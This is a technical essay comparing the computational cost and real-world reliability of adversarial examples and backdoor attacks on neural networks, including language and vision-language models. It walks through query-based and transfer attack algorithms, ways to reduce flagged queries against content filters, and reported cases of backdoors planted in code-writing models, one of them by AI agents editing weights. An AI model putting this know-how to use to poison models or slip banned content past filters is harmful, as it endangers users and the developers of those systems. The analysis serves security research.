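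These figures slightly overstate the computation needed for adversarial examples. As a rule of thumb, the backward half of a training pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward half, because it finds the gradient for the weights as well as for the values passing through the network. An attacker making adversarial examples can skip the gradient for the weights, so each pass takes about as much arithmetic as two forward runs instead of three. Full training therefore takes as much computation as making 187,500 adversarial examples.

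More generally, let $B$ be the passes an attacker spends on planting a backdoor, $P$ the passes spent preparing to make adversarial examples, and $k$ the passes for each one. The backdoor becomes the cheaper attack after

$$N^{*} = \frac{B - P}{k}$$

inputs. Someone who wants to get a few pictures past a filter will never reach 1,250, let alone 125,000. Someone who wants to alter every frame of a video at 30 frames per second will pass 1,250 in 42 seconds and 125,000 in about 70 minutes. The usual comparison is therefore right about the cost of each extra input, but an attacker needs a lot of inputs before that cost exceeds the cost of training a network.

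### When someone else pays

The 5 million passes are part of a backdoor's cost only if the attacker pays for them. In BadNets, the customer has already hired the dishonest company to train a network, so the backdoor adds only the passes for the stamped copies. If the copies enlarge the training set by 10%, the company does 10% more computation.

When an attacker only contributes training data, the developer pays for the training. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic put between 100 and 500 poisoned documents into the training data of language models, the largest of which had 13 billion weights and trained on about 260 billion tokens. In a real attack of this kind, the attacker would only have to write the documents and get them into the data. An attacker who poisons scraped web data may also have to buy a few domain names.

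Clean-label attacks can require some computation from the attacker who contributes the data. If the attacker poisons 0.05% of a set of 50,000 pictures and perturbs each poisoned picture with 40 gradient steps, that is 25 pictures and 1,000 passes. Any surrogate model needed to compute the perturbations requires more computation.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack also uses the victim's computers, which do roughly twice the usual computation on every batch where the altered loss code runs. A victim who tracks training speed might notice the slowdown.

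Adversarial examples also take computation to prepare when the target's weights are secret. In the example above, an attacker who trains a surrogate from scratch runs another 5 million passes. $P$ then equals $B$, so the adversarial attack takes as much preparation as a backdoor that needs full training.

Attackers can often avoid this computation by downloading a network that someone else has trained. Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, took the public network ResNet-152 and trained only its last layer to reproduce the labels that a cloud service gave. This takes little computation because the other layers stay fixed, so the attacker can run each picture through them once and reuse the result.

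Goodman also tried attacking five surrogates at once, so each gradient step took five passes, though not all of the same size. The number of steps ranged from 10 to 200, which means up to 1,000 passes per picture. The extra steps made the changes much fainter, raising the signal-to-noise ratio of the altered pictures from 26.5 to 42.5 decibels. An attacker who doesn't mind visible noise can therefore avoid most of that computation.

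The computation needed for preparation also changes if the attacker uses one perturbation for every input. An attacker with the weights might tune this universal perturbation on 1,000 sample pictures for 40 rounds, which takes 40,000 passes. After that, the attacker only has to add the fixed pattern to each new input, as with a backdoor trigger.

The table shows how much computation the attacker does in each case, assuming networks of equal size, a training set of 50,000 pictures and 40 gradient steps.

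| Attack | Passes before the first input | Passes for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example, weights available | 0 | 40 |
| Adversarial example, one surrogate trained from scratch | 5,000,000 | 40 |
| Adversarial example, five downloaded surrogates | 0 | 200 |
| Universal perturbation, weights available | 40,000 | 0 |
| Backdoor, attacker trains from scratch | 5,000,000 | 0 |
| Backdoor, attacker fine-tunes for one epoch | 50,000 | 0 |
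| Dirty-label backdoor, victim trains | 0 | 0 |

Of the attacks compared here, a backdoor requires the least computation from the attacker, but only because the victim supplies it. If the attacker has to supply all the computation, adversarial examples require less, provided the attacker has the model's weights and targets a modest number of inputs.

### The price of a backdoor in 2026

One epoch on 50,000 pictures is a generous estimate of the training needed to plant a backdoor in a model that already works. Several people have recently planted backdoors in large language models with far fewer examples and published what it cost them.

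In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the security company Semgrep. According to *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, she began with a harmless test, using further training to change the model's coding style. The model learned the new style quickly and kept to it even when told directly to go back to the old one.

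Paxton-Fear then used ten examples to train the model to write code with a security hole that could let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. The model regularly wrote such code afterward, even for new requests and in subject areas the examples had not covered. According to Paxton-Fear, larger models were easier to alter than small ones.

Antipov mentions no trigger, although the news reports call this a backdoor. A model that writes unsafe code whatever the user asks is poisoned, but it doesn't have a backdoor in the usual sense, and ordinary testing might expose it. Antipov gives no success rate beyond "regularly", but the experiment does show how much computation the attack needs. If the training went over the ten examples 20 times, it took 200 passes, the same number as making five adversarial examples with 40 steps each on a model of that size.

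Two other accounts do describe a condition that sets off the bad behaviour. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post, describes a model that behaves as if its instructions contained an extra line telling it to favour one web domain. When it writes a web page, for example, it adds a malicious script. Planting this backdoor took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one A6000 graphics card.

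AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor triggered by the task itself. The author, working alone, trained several open-weight models to insert a malicious change whenever a user asked them to edit the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics card. The models inserted the change in every test on the kernel and behaved normally on every other task the author tried.

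An attacker can also plant a backdoor without training, as with the neuron edits of Zeng and colleagues. Bagchi (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, asked AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to plant backdoors in models that read both pictures and text. The agents inspected the weights, edited some of them and designed a faint visual trigger to match. The backdoors succeeded 93% to 100% of the time in models that screen pictures for banned content, and 78% to 100% of the time in models that read text from pictures. Each backdoor cost less than $30, according to a news report on the work, *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026).

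This method requires no training passes, but the agent is itself a very large network that runs once for every token it writes while studying the target. The attacker pays for that computation through the price of using the agent.

All these attackers started with a model that someone else had trained at great expense. With free weights, attackers need little computation of their own to add a backdoor or obtain a surrogate model.

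### Query attacks that use scores

An attacker who has neither the target model's weights nor a good surrogate usually needs many queries to find an adversarial example, and the target runs one forward pass for each query.

If the target returns a score for every label, the attacker can keep track of the margin, the amount by which the true label $y$ leads its nearest rival. With $f_j(x)$ for the score of label $j$,

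$$M(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x)$$

The margin is positive while the network still prefers the true label. As *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) sets out the problem, an untargeted attacker tries to make it negative without exceeding either the perturbation budget or a limit on queries. One common method estimates the gradient and then proceeds much like projected gradient descent:

1. Choose $m$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$, each a small change to all the pixels at once.
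2. For each direction, query the target at $x + hu_i$ and $x - hu_i$, where $h$ is a small number, and compute the margin at both points.
3. Combine the answers into an estimate of the gradient:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{M(x+hu_i) - M(x-hu_i)}{2h}\,u_i$$

4. Move every pixel a small step against the sign of $\hat g$, and project the picture back into the perturbation budget.
5. Start again from the new picture. Stop when the margin turns negative or the queries run out.

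The formula weights each direction by the slope measured along it, so the directions that raise the margin most steeply get the largest weights. If the attacker draws the directions from a standard normal distribution, the average approaches the true gradient as $m$ grows.

Measuring the slope separately for all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour picture would take about 301,000 queries for a single step, which is too slow for the attacker. Measuring it along 50 random directions instead takes 100 queries per step. The resulting estimate is very noisy, but it only has to point somewhat downhill. A hundred such steps take 10,000 queries, whereas an attacker with the weights would get a hundred exact gradients from a hundred passes.

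The other common method, random search, doesn't use the gradient. The attacker makes a random change to the picture, sends one query and keeps the change if the margin falls. A bad guess wastes only one query. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a well-known example from 2020, the Square attack, which changes square blocks of the picture.

### Query attacks that use only labels

If the target returns only its top label, the attacker has to work at the decision boundary. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) divides the usual procedure into two stages, first finding a point on the boundary and then reducing the size of the change to the input.

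Many of these attacks search over directions instead of pictures. For a direction $d$ of length 1, let

$$r(d) = \min\{\,r > 0 : \text{the label of } x + r\,d \text{ is not } y\,\}$$

This is the distance from the original picture to the boundary in that direction. The attacker wants the direction with the shortest distance, and looks for it as follows:

1. Find any direction in which a large enough change makes the label wrong. For a targeted attack, the attacker can head towards a picture of the target class.
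2. Locate the boundary along that direction by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length.
3. Tilt the direction slightly at random and query the picture at the same distance as before. If the label is wrong, the boundary is nearer in the tilted direction. If the label is right, it is farther away.
4. Repeat with many tilts and combine the answers to decide which way to turn.
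5. Turn the direction, locate the boundary again and continue until the change fits the perturbation budget or the queries run out.

Attacks of this kind need more queries because step 3 gives the attacker only a yes or no for each query, rather than a score that changes with every small alteration.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries with momentum, a standard optimisation method. The attack keeps a running total of recent changes in its search direction, predicts the next direction and estimates the gradient there. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10 it used queries more efficiently than 13 earlier attacks. Xu and colleagues still describe the number of queries as a "major obstacle" to using label-only attacks in practice.

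### How many queries attackers need

Attacks on hidden models need far fewer queries than they used to. In 2020 Goodman wrote that earlier attacks needed tens of thousands of queries for a high-resolution picture, and cited one that succeeded 95.5% of the time with an average of 104,342 queries per picture. That takes about 1,300 times as much computation as a 40-step attack that uses the model's weights, if the networks are the same size. The target's owner runs the computation for the queries, and the attacker pays whatever the owner charges. At a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand queries, attacking one picture would cost $104.

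*Random Logit Scaling* says that the most powerful attacks that read scores need "only dozens of queries", compared with thousands for attacks that see only labels. A few dozen queries would cost a few cents at the same hypothetical price. The Square attack was already this efficient in 2020, so Goodman's figure was out of date almost as soon as it appeared.

The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the attacker may change. The Square attack can alter the whole picture slightly, while *STROKE* (2026) covers only about 1% or 2% of it and reaches high success rates on ImageNet photographs within a few thousand queries. A limit of 100 queries is very tight for label-only attacks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* explains that the usual starting directions are often so far from the decision boundary that the attacker can't refine them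 before the queries run out.

An average query count can also leave out the failures. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 90 of 100 pictures after 50 queries each, and gives up on the other ten after 5,000 each. The average over the successes is 50 queries, but the attacker sent 54,500 in total, or about 606 per success. A query count therefore means little without the success rate and the limit at which the attacker gave up.

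Defenders can increase the number of queries an attacker needs. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes multiplying all of the network's raw scores by the same random positive number before they reach the user. This leaves the top label unchanged but disturbs the small differences in score that the attacker is trying to measure. It doesn't affect attacks that use only labels, but those already need more queries.

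Using a surrogate model can reduce the number of queries to the target to almost none. Goodman's attack on four cloud services used two queries per picture, apparently one to obtain the service's label and one to submit the finished picture. Goodman contrasts this with "millions of queries in previous studies", although the one precise figure the paper gives for an earlier attack is 104,342. The attacker computes gradient steps on the surrogate instead, and risks the finished picture failing on the target.

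### Queries that raise suspicion

Counting every query as equal makes sense if the attacker only pays a fee. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that it is the wrong measure for systems whose job is to catch bad inputs, such as malware or banned images. A query that the system flags as bad may lead it to slow down or suspend the attacker's account, so it costs more than one that passes. If $Q$ is the total number of queries, $Q_{\text{flag}}$ the number flagged, $c$ the ordinary price and $c_{\text{flag}}$ the extra cost of a flag, the attacker's bill is

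$$c\,Q + c_{\text{flag}}\,Q_{\text{flag}}$$

and $c_{\text{flag}}$ may be thousands of times larger than $c$.

Label-only attacks are much harder against a service that closes accounts after repeated flags. An attacker who wants a banned image to pass has to query images near the boundary between "banned" and "allowed", and roughly half of those queries are likely to be flagged. An attack with 5,000 queries would then produce about 2,500 flags. If the service closes an account after ten flags, the attacker needs about 250 accounts for one picture.

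An attacker can draw fewer flags by making more queries overall. If the boundary lies somewhere among 1,000 positions along a line, repeated halving finds it in ten queries, about five of them flagged. The attacker could instead start from the allowed end and move 32 positions at a time until the first flag, then go back one jump and advance one position at a time until the second flag. This takes up to 63 queries but draws at most two flags.

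Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing label-only attacks sent large numbers of flagged queries. They designed versions that sent fewer, but these often needed many more queries in total. Published query counts may therefore make attacks on content filters look easier than they are. This concern applies less to a service that only names the objects in a photograph, because the label "cat" is no more suspicious than "dog". Such a service could still detect thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account.

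A backdoor attacker avoids this cost if the trigger works reliably, since each picture needs only one submission.

### Are adversarial examples too slow for real time?

Li and colleagues give no timings for their claim that adversarial attacks often can't run in real time. Whether they are right depends on how much the attacker knows and how long the attacker has between seeing an input and submitting it.

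A video at 30 frames per second leaves the attacker 33 milliseconds for each frame. If the attacker has the weights, and each gradient step (running the network forward, then working backward to the pixels) takes 10 milliseconds, three steps fit in that time. Forty steps take 400 milliseconds, the length of 12 frames, so the attacker would finish too late. More hardware helps only to a point, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

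Queries over the internet are slower. If each answer takes a tenth of a second, 36 queries sent one after another take 3.6 seconds, and 104,342 take almost three hours. An attacker who estimates gradients can send all the queries for one step together, so 10,000 queries in batches of 100 could take as little as ten seconds. Random search is harder to batch because each change builds on the last one kept. Either way, an attacker who must query the target for each frame can't keep up with live video.

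But most attackers have no such deadline. Someone who wants to upload a banned picture can spend a day preparing it. The stop-sign stickers that Eykholt and colleagues made needed no further computation once printed. An attacker with a universal perturbation can add it to live video or sound as quickly as a backdoor attacker adds a trigger. Li and colleagues concede on the same page that attacks using one perturbation for all inputs "seem to be the same" as backdoor attacks at this stage.

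Their objection therefore applies to attackers who need a new perturbation for each input and can't see that input until moments before the model receives it. Backdoor attackers can face some of that delay too. Li and colleagues describe backdoors in which a second neural network generates a different, invisible trigger to suit each picture. The attacker has to run that network on each input before submitting it. One forward run takes about as long as a single gradient step, and much less time than 40.

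## How well adversarial examples transfer to models the attacker cannot see

An attacker who cannot see the target's weights or pay for thousands of queries can make the adversarial example on a surrogate model and submit only the finished picture. Published success rates for these transfer attacks vary widely, and every one depends heavily on what the researchers counted as a success. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four commercial image services this way and succeeded about one time in seven on average. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) got GPT-5.4 to misdescribe 81.7% of the pictures they altered. The usual claim that transfer attacks often fail holds up better when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer.

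### Why a surrogate can stand in for the target

Two networks trained to recognise the same things from similar pictures tend to use similar features, meaning patterns in the pixels such as the texture of fur. If both use fur to recognise a cat, a change to the picture that disguises the fur from one will probably disguise it from the other.

The two networks don't have to be very alike. Write $g_s$ and $g_t$ for the gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels on the surrogate and on the target. If the attacker takes one fast-gradient-sign step on the surrogate, the target's loss changes by roughly

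$$\varepsilon \sum_i g_{t,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})$$

A pixel value where the two gradients have the same sign raises the target's loss, and one where the signs differ lowers it. Suppose the signs agree at a fraction $q$ of the pixel values, and that agreement is no more common where the gradient is large. The change is then

$$\varepsilon\,(2q-1)\sum_i |g_{t,i}|$$

An attacker with the target's own weights has $q = 1$. At $q = 0.6$ the attacker gets a fifth of the effect at $q = 1$, which may well be enough when it accumulates over 150,000 pixel values. At $q = 0.5$ the surrogate is useless. These figures are only approximations for small steps, since real networks aren't linear.

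Some of the best evidence that shared training helps adversarial examples transfer comes from models that match pictures with captions. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and a picture and its caption should get similar lists. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples on one CLIP model and tried them on a second with a quite different network design. They counted an attack as successful if the correct match no longer ranked first. The attack succeeded 83.5% of the time when the task was to find the caption for a picture, and 84.7% when it was to find the picture for a caption. Against ALBEF, which differs in both design and training method, the rates were 32.0% and 49.9%. OpenAI trained both CLIP models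 on the same data in the same way, so shared training seems to have mattered more here than shared design.

Similarity between two models can't fully explain transfer, because it doesn't account for examples transferring better in one direction than the other. Examples that Shen and colleagues made on ALBEF fooled the first CLIP model 62.3% and 69.9% of the time, far more often than examples made on that CLIP model fooled ALBEF. Some models must be better surrogates than others, or easier targets.

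The 84% also overstates what a change to the picture can do. Shen and colleagues changed each picture by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, but they also replaced one word of the caption. When they separated the two changes, with CLIP as the surrogate and a model called TCL as the target, the results were as follows:

| What the attacker changes | Success, finding the caption | Success, finding the picture |
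|---|---|---|
| Picture and one word | 33.8% | 53.0% |
| One word only | 20.1% | 40.4% |
| Picture only | 13.9% | 18.7% |

### Why transfer fails

Gradient attacks can overfit, which means they exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that no other network has. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under the same conditions, on 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16 levels. Their usual surrogate was ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 itself only 49.2% of the time, and seven other undefended networks 28.5% of the time on average. Ten smaller steps fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time and the other seven only 19.6%. The extra steps made the attack almost perfect on the surrogate and worse everywhere else. (Wang and colleagues include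 the surrogate in their own averages, which hides much of this difference.)

Models can also rely on different parts of the same picture. Zhang and colleagues studied vision-language models, which take a picture and some text and write a reply. One of them, the open model LLaVA, uses a CLIP image encoder. Zhang and colleagues marked the 20% of the picture that mattered most to the encoder alone and the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA as a whole, then divided the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered. The result averaged 0.112. Two regions of that size chosen at random would share 4% of the picture and cover 36% between them, which gives 0.111. So knowing which regions mattered most to the encoder did not help predict which mattered most to LLaVA.

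A service may also shrink, crop or recompress an uploaded picture before the network processes it, and any of these steps can remove faint changes. JPEG compression cut the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o from 16.6% to 8.4% when they used a single surrogate. Some researchers test pictures with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files cannot store, so their results don't account for even the slight changes caused by saving the picture. Wang and colleagues recommend saving it as a normal file before testing.

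Finally, the target may use different labels from the surrogate. Mao and colleagues sent Amazon's Rekognition service a photograph of a baseball, and it returned three reasonable labels: "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. An attacker whose surrogate has ten labels cannot tell how a change that switches the surrogate's label from "baseball" to another will affect such a list.

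### Four commercial services in 2022

Mao and colleagues ran the first large, systematic test of transfer attacks on deployed services. They combined different surrogate models, ways of training them and attack methods into 180 settings, and used each setting to alter the same 200 photographs. They sent the resulting 36,000 pictures to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud.

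To score the replies, they reviewed each service's labels for the original pictures and listed by hand the acceptable ones for each object. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two. An untargeted attack succeeded if no acceptable label remained. For targeted attacks, they checked whether the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate.

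| Service | No correct label remained | Surrogate's wrong label appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These averages cover the 162 settings that used ResNet surrogates. Aliyun's second figure can be higher than its first because a service returns several labels at once, so a wrong label can appear next to the right one. The second column is a lenient test of a targeted attack, since the attacker accepts whatever wrong label the surrogate produces instead of choosing one in advance. Mao and colleagues discourage using the figures to rank the services, because the results depend on their choice of ten object classes and on their hand-made lists.

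Simple attacks succeeded most often. The fast gradient sign method succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than projected gradient descent, which is consistent with the overfitting that Wang and colleagues later measured. Two methods that look for the smallest possible change succeeded about 12 points less often than the fast gradient sign method. This is as expected, because a picture that only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary won't fool the target if the target's boundary is slightly farther away.

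More accurate surrogates did not reliably help either. Pretraining the surrogates on a large dataset made them about 5% more accurate, but it lowered untargeted success by about 2 points and raised targeted success by about the same amount. Mao and colleagues concluded that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error.

An average over all these settings estimates how well an attacker would do by picking a method at random. Mao and colleagues call it a measure of what "inexperienced attackers" could expect. A skilled attacker would have done better even in 2022, though probably not as well as an attacker using today's methods.

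### Attacks designed to transfer

Most of the improvement since then comes from making the perturbation depend less on any one network. Momentum, which Xu and colleagues used to save queries, has served this purpose since 2018, with a running total of past gradients:

$$g^{(k+1)} = \mu\, g^{(k)} + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\|_1}$$

The attacker steps in the direction $\mathrm{sign}(g^{(k+1)})$, using a running total of gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. The number $\mu$ sets how much of the old total to keep. In Wang and colleagues' tests, momentum raised the average success rate on the seven other networks from 19.6% to 34.3%.

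**Transformed inputs.** The attacker can also compute each gradient on randomly altered copies of the picture. A perturbation that works only when every pixel is exactly in place will fail on most copies, so the search tends to find changes that still work after small shifts and rescalings. Those changes are also more likely to survive the target's preprocessing. A 2019 method that randomly resizes and pads the picture reached 50.9% on the same seven networks. The best method in the benchmark, OPS, combines many transformations with random noise and reached 96.5%, still with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate.

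An adversarial example made to fool several surrogate networks at once is less likely to exploit a peculiarity of one of them. Wang and colleagues tested this on four vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. An attack that used momentum, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, fooled the transformers 22.8% of the time on average. With four surrogates, none of them a transformer, the rate rose to 54.4%.

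The two remedies fit into one formula. For $M$ surrogates with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ and random transformations $a$, the untargeted attacker looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L(\theta_m, a(x'), y)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over the transformations. This costs more computation. Four surrogates, ten copies of the picture and ten steps take 400 passes instead of 10. Wang and colleagues complain that papers often leave this cost out, and that some newer methods do no better than older ones the papers never compared them with.

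**Shared image encoders.** Vision-language models offer the attacker another shortcut, because developers often build them around an image encoder that anyone can download. The attacker can ignore the half of the model that writes text and push the encoder's output for the altered picture, $E(x')$, as far as possible from its output for the original:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\; 1 - \cos\big(E(x'), E(x)\big)$$

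If the target uses the same encoder as the attacker's own model, the attacker has white-box access to part of the target. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes such an attack on five open vision-language models. The attack made the models leave a chosen object out of their descriptions 76.8% of the time and add an absent object 70.2% of the time. These rates don't measure transfer to a fully hidden model, because the attacker knew which encoder to use.

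Zhang and colleagues measured how often an attack on LLaVA succeeds when the attacker guesses the wrong image encoder. The attack succeeded 55.4% of the time with LLaVA's own encoder, 36.6% with a smaller CLIP model and 34.2% with SigLIP, a similar encoder from Google. With DINOv2, which Meta trained on pictures without captions, it succeeded 19.6% of the time.

### Attacks on GPT-5.4 and other commercial models

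OpenAI and Google don't reveal which image encoders their models use, so an attacker can only guess. Zhang and colleagues assumed that any such model must attend to the things a caption would mention. Their attack obtains a short caption for the picture and uses CLIP to find the patches that match the caption. It allots more of the perturbation budget to those patches and pushes their encodings away from the originals. The attack never queries the target model while altering the picture.

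With one CLIP surrogate, the attack succeeded 16.6% of the time on GPT-4o and 12.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Anyone who stopped there would have agreed with the usual comparison. But with three CLIP surrogates and transformed inputs, the rates were much higher:

| Target | Zhang and colleagues' attack | A 2023 attack with the same two aids |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.8% | 36.9% |
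| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 53.3% |

Even the 2023 attack fooled GPT-5.4 more than half the time with the extra surrogates and transformed inputs. GPT-5.4 was also no harder to fool than GPT-4o, which is about two years older. OpenAI has since released newer models, but these figures are no evidence that general progress makes models resistant to such attacks.

An attack counts as successful here if the model's caption no longer fits the original picture. The attacker doesn't choose the new caption, and Zhang and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work. Any sufficiently wrong caption might get a banned image past a filter, but this kind of attack would be much less useful to someone who wants the model to read a particular false instruction or name a particular person.

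Zhang and colleagues also altered 100 chest X-rays and asked GPT-4.1 to choose among four diagnoses. It chose wrongly for 61% of them, which they call "alarming", but random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. They don't report GPT-4.1's error rate on the unaltered X-rays, so readers can't tell how many of the mistakes the attack caused.

### How the test changes the result

**The perturbation budget.** Shen and colleagues allowed a change of 2 levels, Zhang and colleagues 8, and Wang and colleagues 16, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Even the 8 isn't what it seems. Zhang and colleagues' budget is an average over the picture, and their method gives every pixel a fifth of it and distributes the rest according to how well each region matches the caption. A pixel with three times the average match may change by

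$$0.2 \times 8 + 3 \times 0.8 \times 8 = 20.8 \text{ levels.}$$

The attack changes some pixels more than others by design, but a competing method that can change each pixel by at most 8 levels has a stricter limit.

A larger perturbation budget has a limited effect if the surrogate is poor. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16, still with one surrogate, success rose from about 55% to 66% on LLaVA but reached only about 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini. The extra surrogates and transformed inputs raised success far more.

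With a very large budget, the changes may simply spoil the picture. Without using gradients, Mao and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 levels, and kept trying until the result fooled their surrogate. Google misclassified 39.1% of these pictures, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%, well above the averages for the 162 settings. Success was closely correlated with the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, and only weakly with the largest change to any one pixel. At budgets like this, a high success rate is weak evidence of transfer unless the researchers also report how often random noise of the same size fools the target.

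**The attacker's goal.** Wang and colleagues tested several methods in both targeted and untargeted attacks, running the targeted attacks for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for 10. The table gives the average success rate on the seven undefended networks other than the surrogate.

| Method | Any wrong label | One chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Style transfer (STM) | 79.3% | 15.1% |
| Elastic warping (DeCoWA) | 81.8% | 25.9% |
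| Shuffled and rotated blocks (BSR) | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| Learned mixture of transformations (L2T) | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| Many transformations with random noise (OPS) | 96.5% | 23.7% |

An untargeted attacker only needs to hide the original object, and similar networks rely on similar evidence for that object. A targeted attacker must also add evidence for a chosen label, and the surrogate and the target may rely on different evidence for that label. Using several surrogates is not enough by itself, since a plain targeted attack on several surrogates succeeded less than 1% of the time on each of the four transformers.

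L2T's result suggests that targeted examples can sometimes transfer between research models. Wang and colleagues give it little attention and name a different method as the best, even though L2T scores higher in their table. However, L2T's targeted success rate was below 3% against four of the five defended models. OPS is a strange exception, with targeted success of 36% to 70% on the defended models, higher than its average on the undefended ones.

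Wang and colleagues count every altered picture that the target model gets wrong, including any it would have got wrong without the attack. One of their defended models had an error rate of 39.7% under the plain ten-step attack, 40.0% under the one-step attack and 40.6% with momentum. Because the rate hardly changes between attacks, most of these errors would probably have occurred without an attack.

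Zhang and colleagues' results for other tasks show how much the error rate before an attack can matter. GPT-4o misclassified 2.2% of small photographs before the attack and 32.0% after it, so the attack clearly worked. On questions about text in pictures, the open model BLIP-2 was wrong 88.8% of the time before the attack and 93.6% after it. Reporting a 93.6% success rate would credit the attack with errors the model already made. Zhang and colleagues say they count only answers that change from right to wrong, but by that definition the rates for unaltered pictures should all be zero.

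Captions are harder to score because a picture has many correct descriptions. Zhang and colleagues asked another vision-language model whether each caption was a reasonable description of the original picture. When they compared four models as judges on 100 examples, pairs of judges agreed between 84% and 98% of the time. That is enough agreement to tell 80% from 17%, but not to rank two attacks a few points apart. They did not check the judges against people on a large scale.

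A stricter definition of success can greatly lower the reported success rates. In *One Object, Multiple Lies*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to alter a single picture so that a model would mistake one object for another, such as a cat for a dog, whatever the user asked it to do. Their main measure counts a picture as a success only if the model makes the mistake in all four tasks, which include describing the picture and locating the object. If failures were independent across tasks, an attack that worked 70% of the time on each task would work on all four only 24% of the time.

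An attack can score higher on a loose measure and still be less useful. *ADVEDM* tested an older method that removed the chosen object from the description 85.2% of the time but preserved only 11.3% of the picture's other content, compared with 66.7% for the new method. A robot or car may report an error if the description is nonsensical, but a car may keep driving if the description makes sense and only leaves out a pedestrian.

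### What repeated tries add

A low success rate matters less if the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$ after five attempts and more than 95% after fourteen. At the average success rate Mao and colleagues report for Amazon, about 7%, the chance after five attempts would be 30%.

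But attempts are rarely independent. If a service always gives the same answer to the same file, submitting a rejected file five times won't help. Making five versions on the same surrogate is a little better, but they will tend to exploit the same features, and all five will fail if the target doesn't use those features. Some pictures are also harder to attack, and every version may fail if the photograph shows an object large and clear from a familiar angle.

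Suppose each attempt has a 35% chance of success on half the pictures and a 5% chance on the other half. The average is still 20%, but after five attempts the attacker succeeds on 88% of the easy pictures and 23% of the hard ones, or 56% overall. In the extreme case, a fifth of the pictures always work and the rest never do, so five attempts succeed no more often than one. Differences between pictures can only lower the result from the 67% that the formula gives, because extra attempts go to pictures that have already worked or never will.

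The attacker can make the attempts more independent by changing more than the perturbation. For example, an attacker who wants to get any one of a hundred advertisements past a filter can use a different picture and a different surrogate each time. The attacker has fewer options when the task is to disguise one particular photograph. In both cases, the attacker needs to find out which attempts worked, and each failure may count against the attacker's account, as in a query attack.

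Some attackers need every attempt to succeed. A car's software might act on a sign only after reading it the same way in ten successive video frames. If the frames were independent, an attack that works on 80% of them would succeed only 11% of the time. But successive frames are nearly identical, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next, which makes the attacker's chances higher than 11%.

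## How reliably backdoors take hold, survive and escape detection

Backdoor papers often report success rates near 100%, well above most rates for transfer attacks. But the researchers usually put the poison into the training data themselves, test the model right after training and paste the trigger into the test pictures digitally. An attacker outside the laboratory can fail at any of these steps.

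### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an attacker contributes poisoned examples to a dataset that a developer may use. Let $E$ be the event that the poison enters the training data, $S$ that the model learns the backdoor and still has it when people use the model, and $R$ that the trigger reaches the model and the model recognises it. Then

$$P(\text{attack works}) = P(E)\times P(S \mid E)\times P(R \mid E, S)$$

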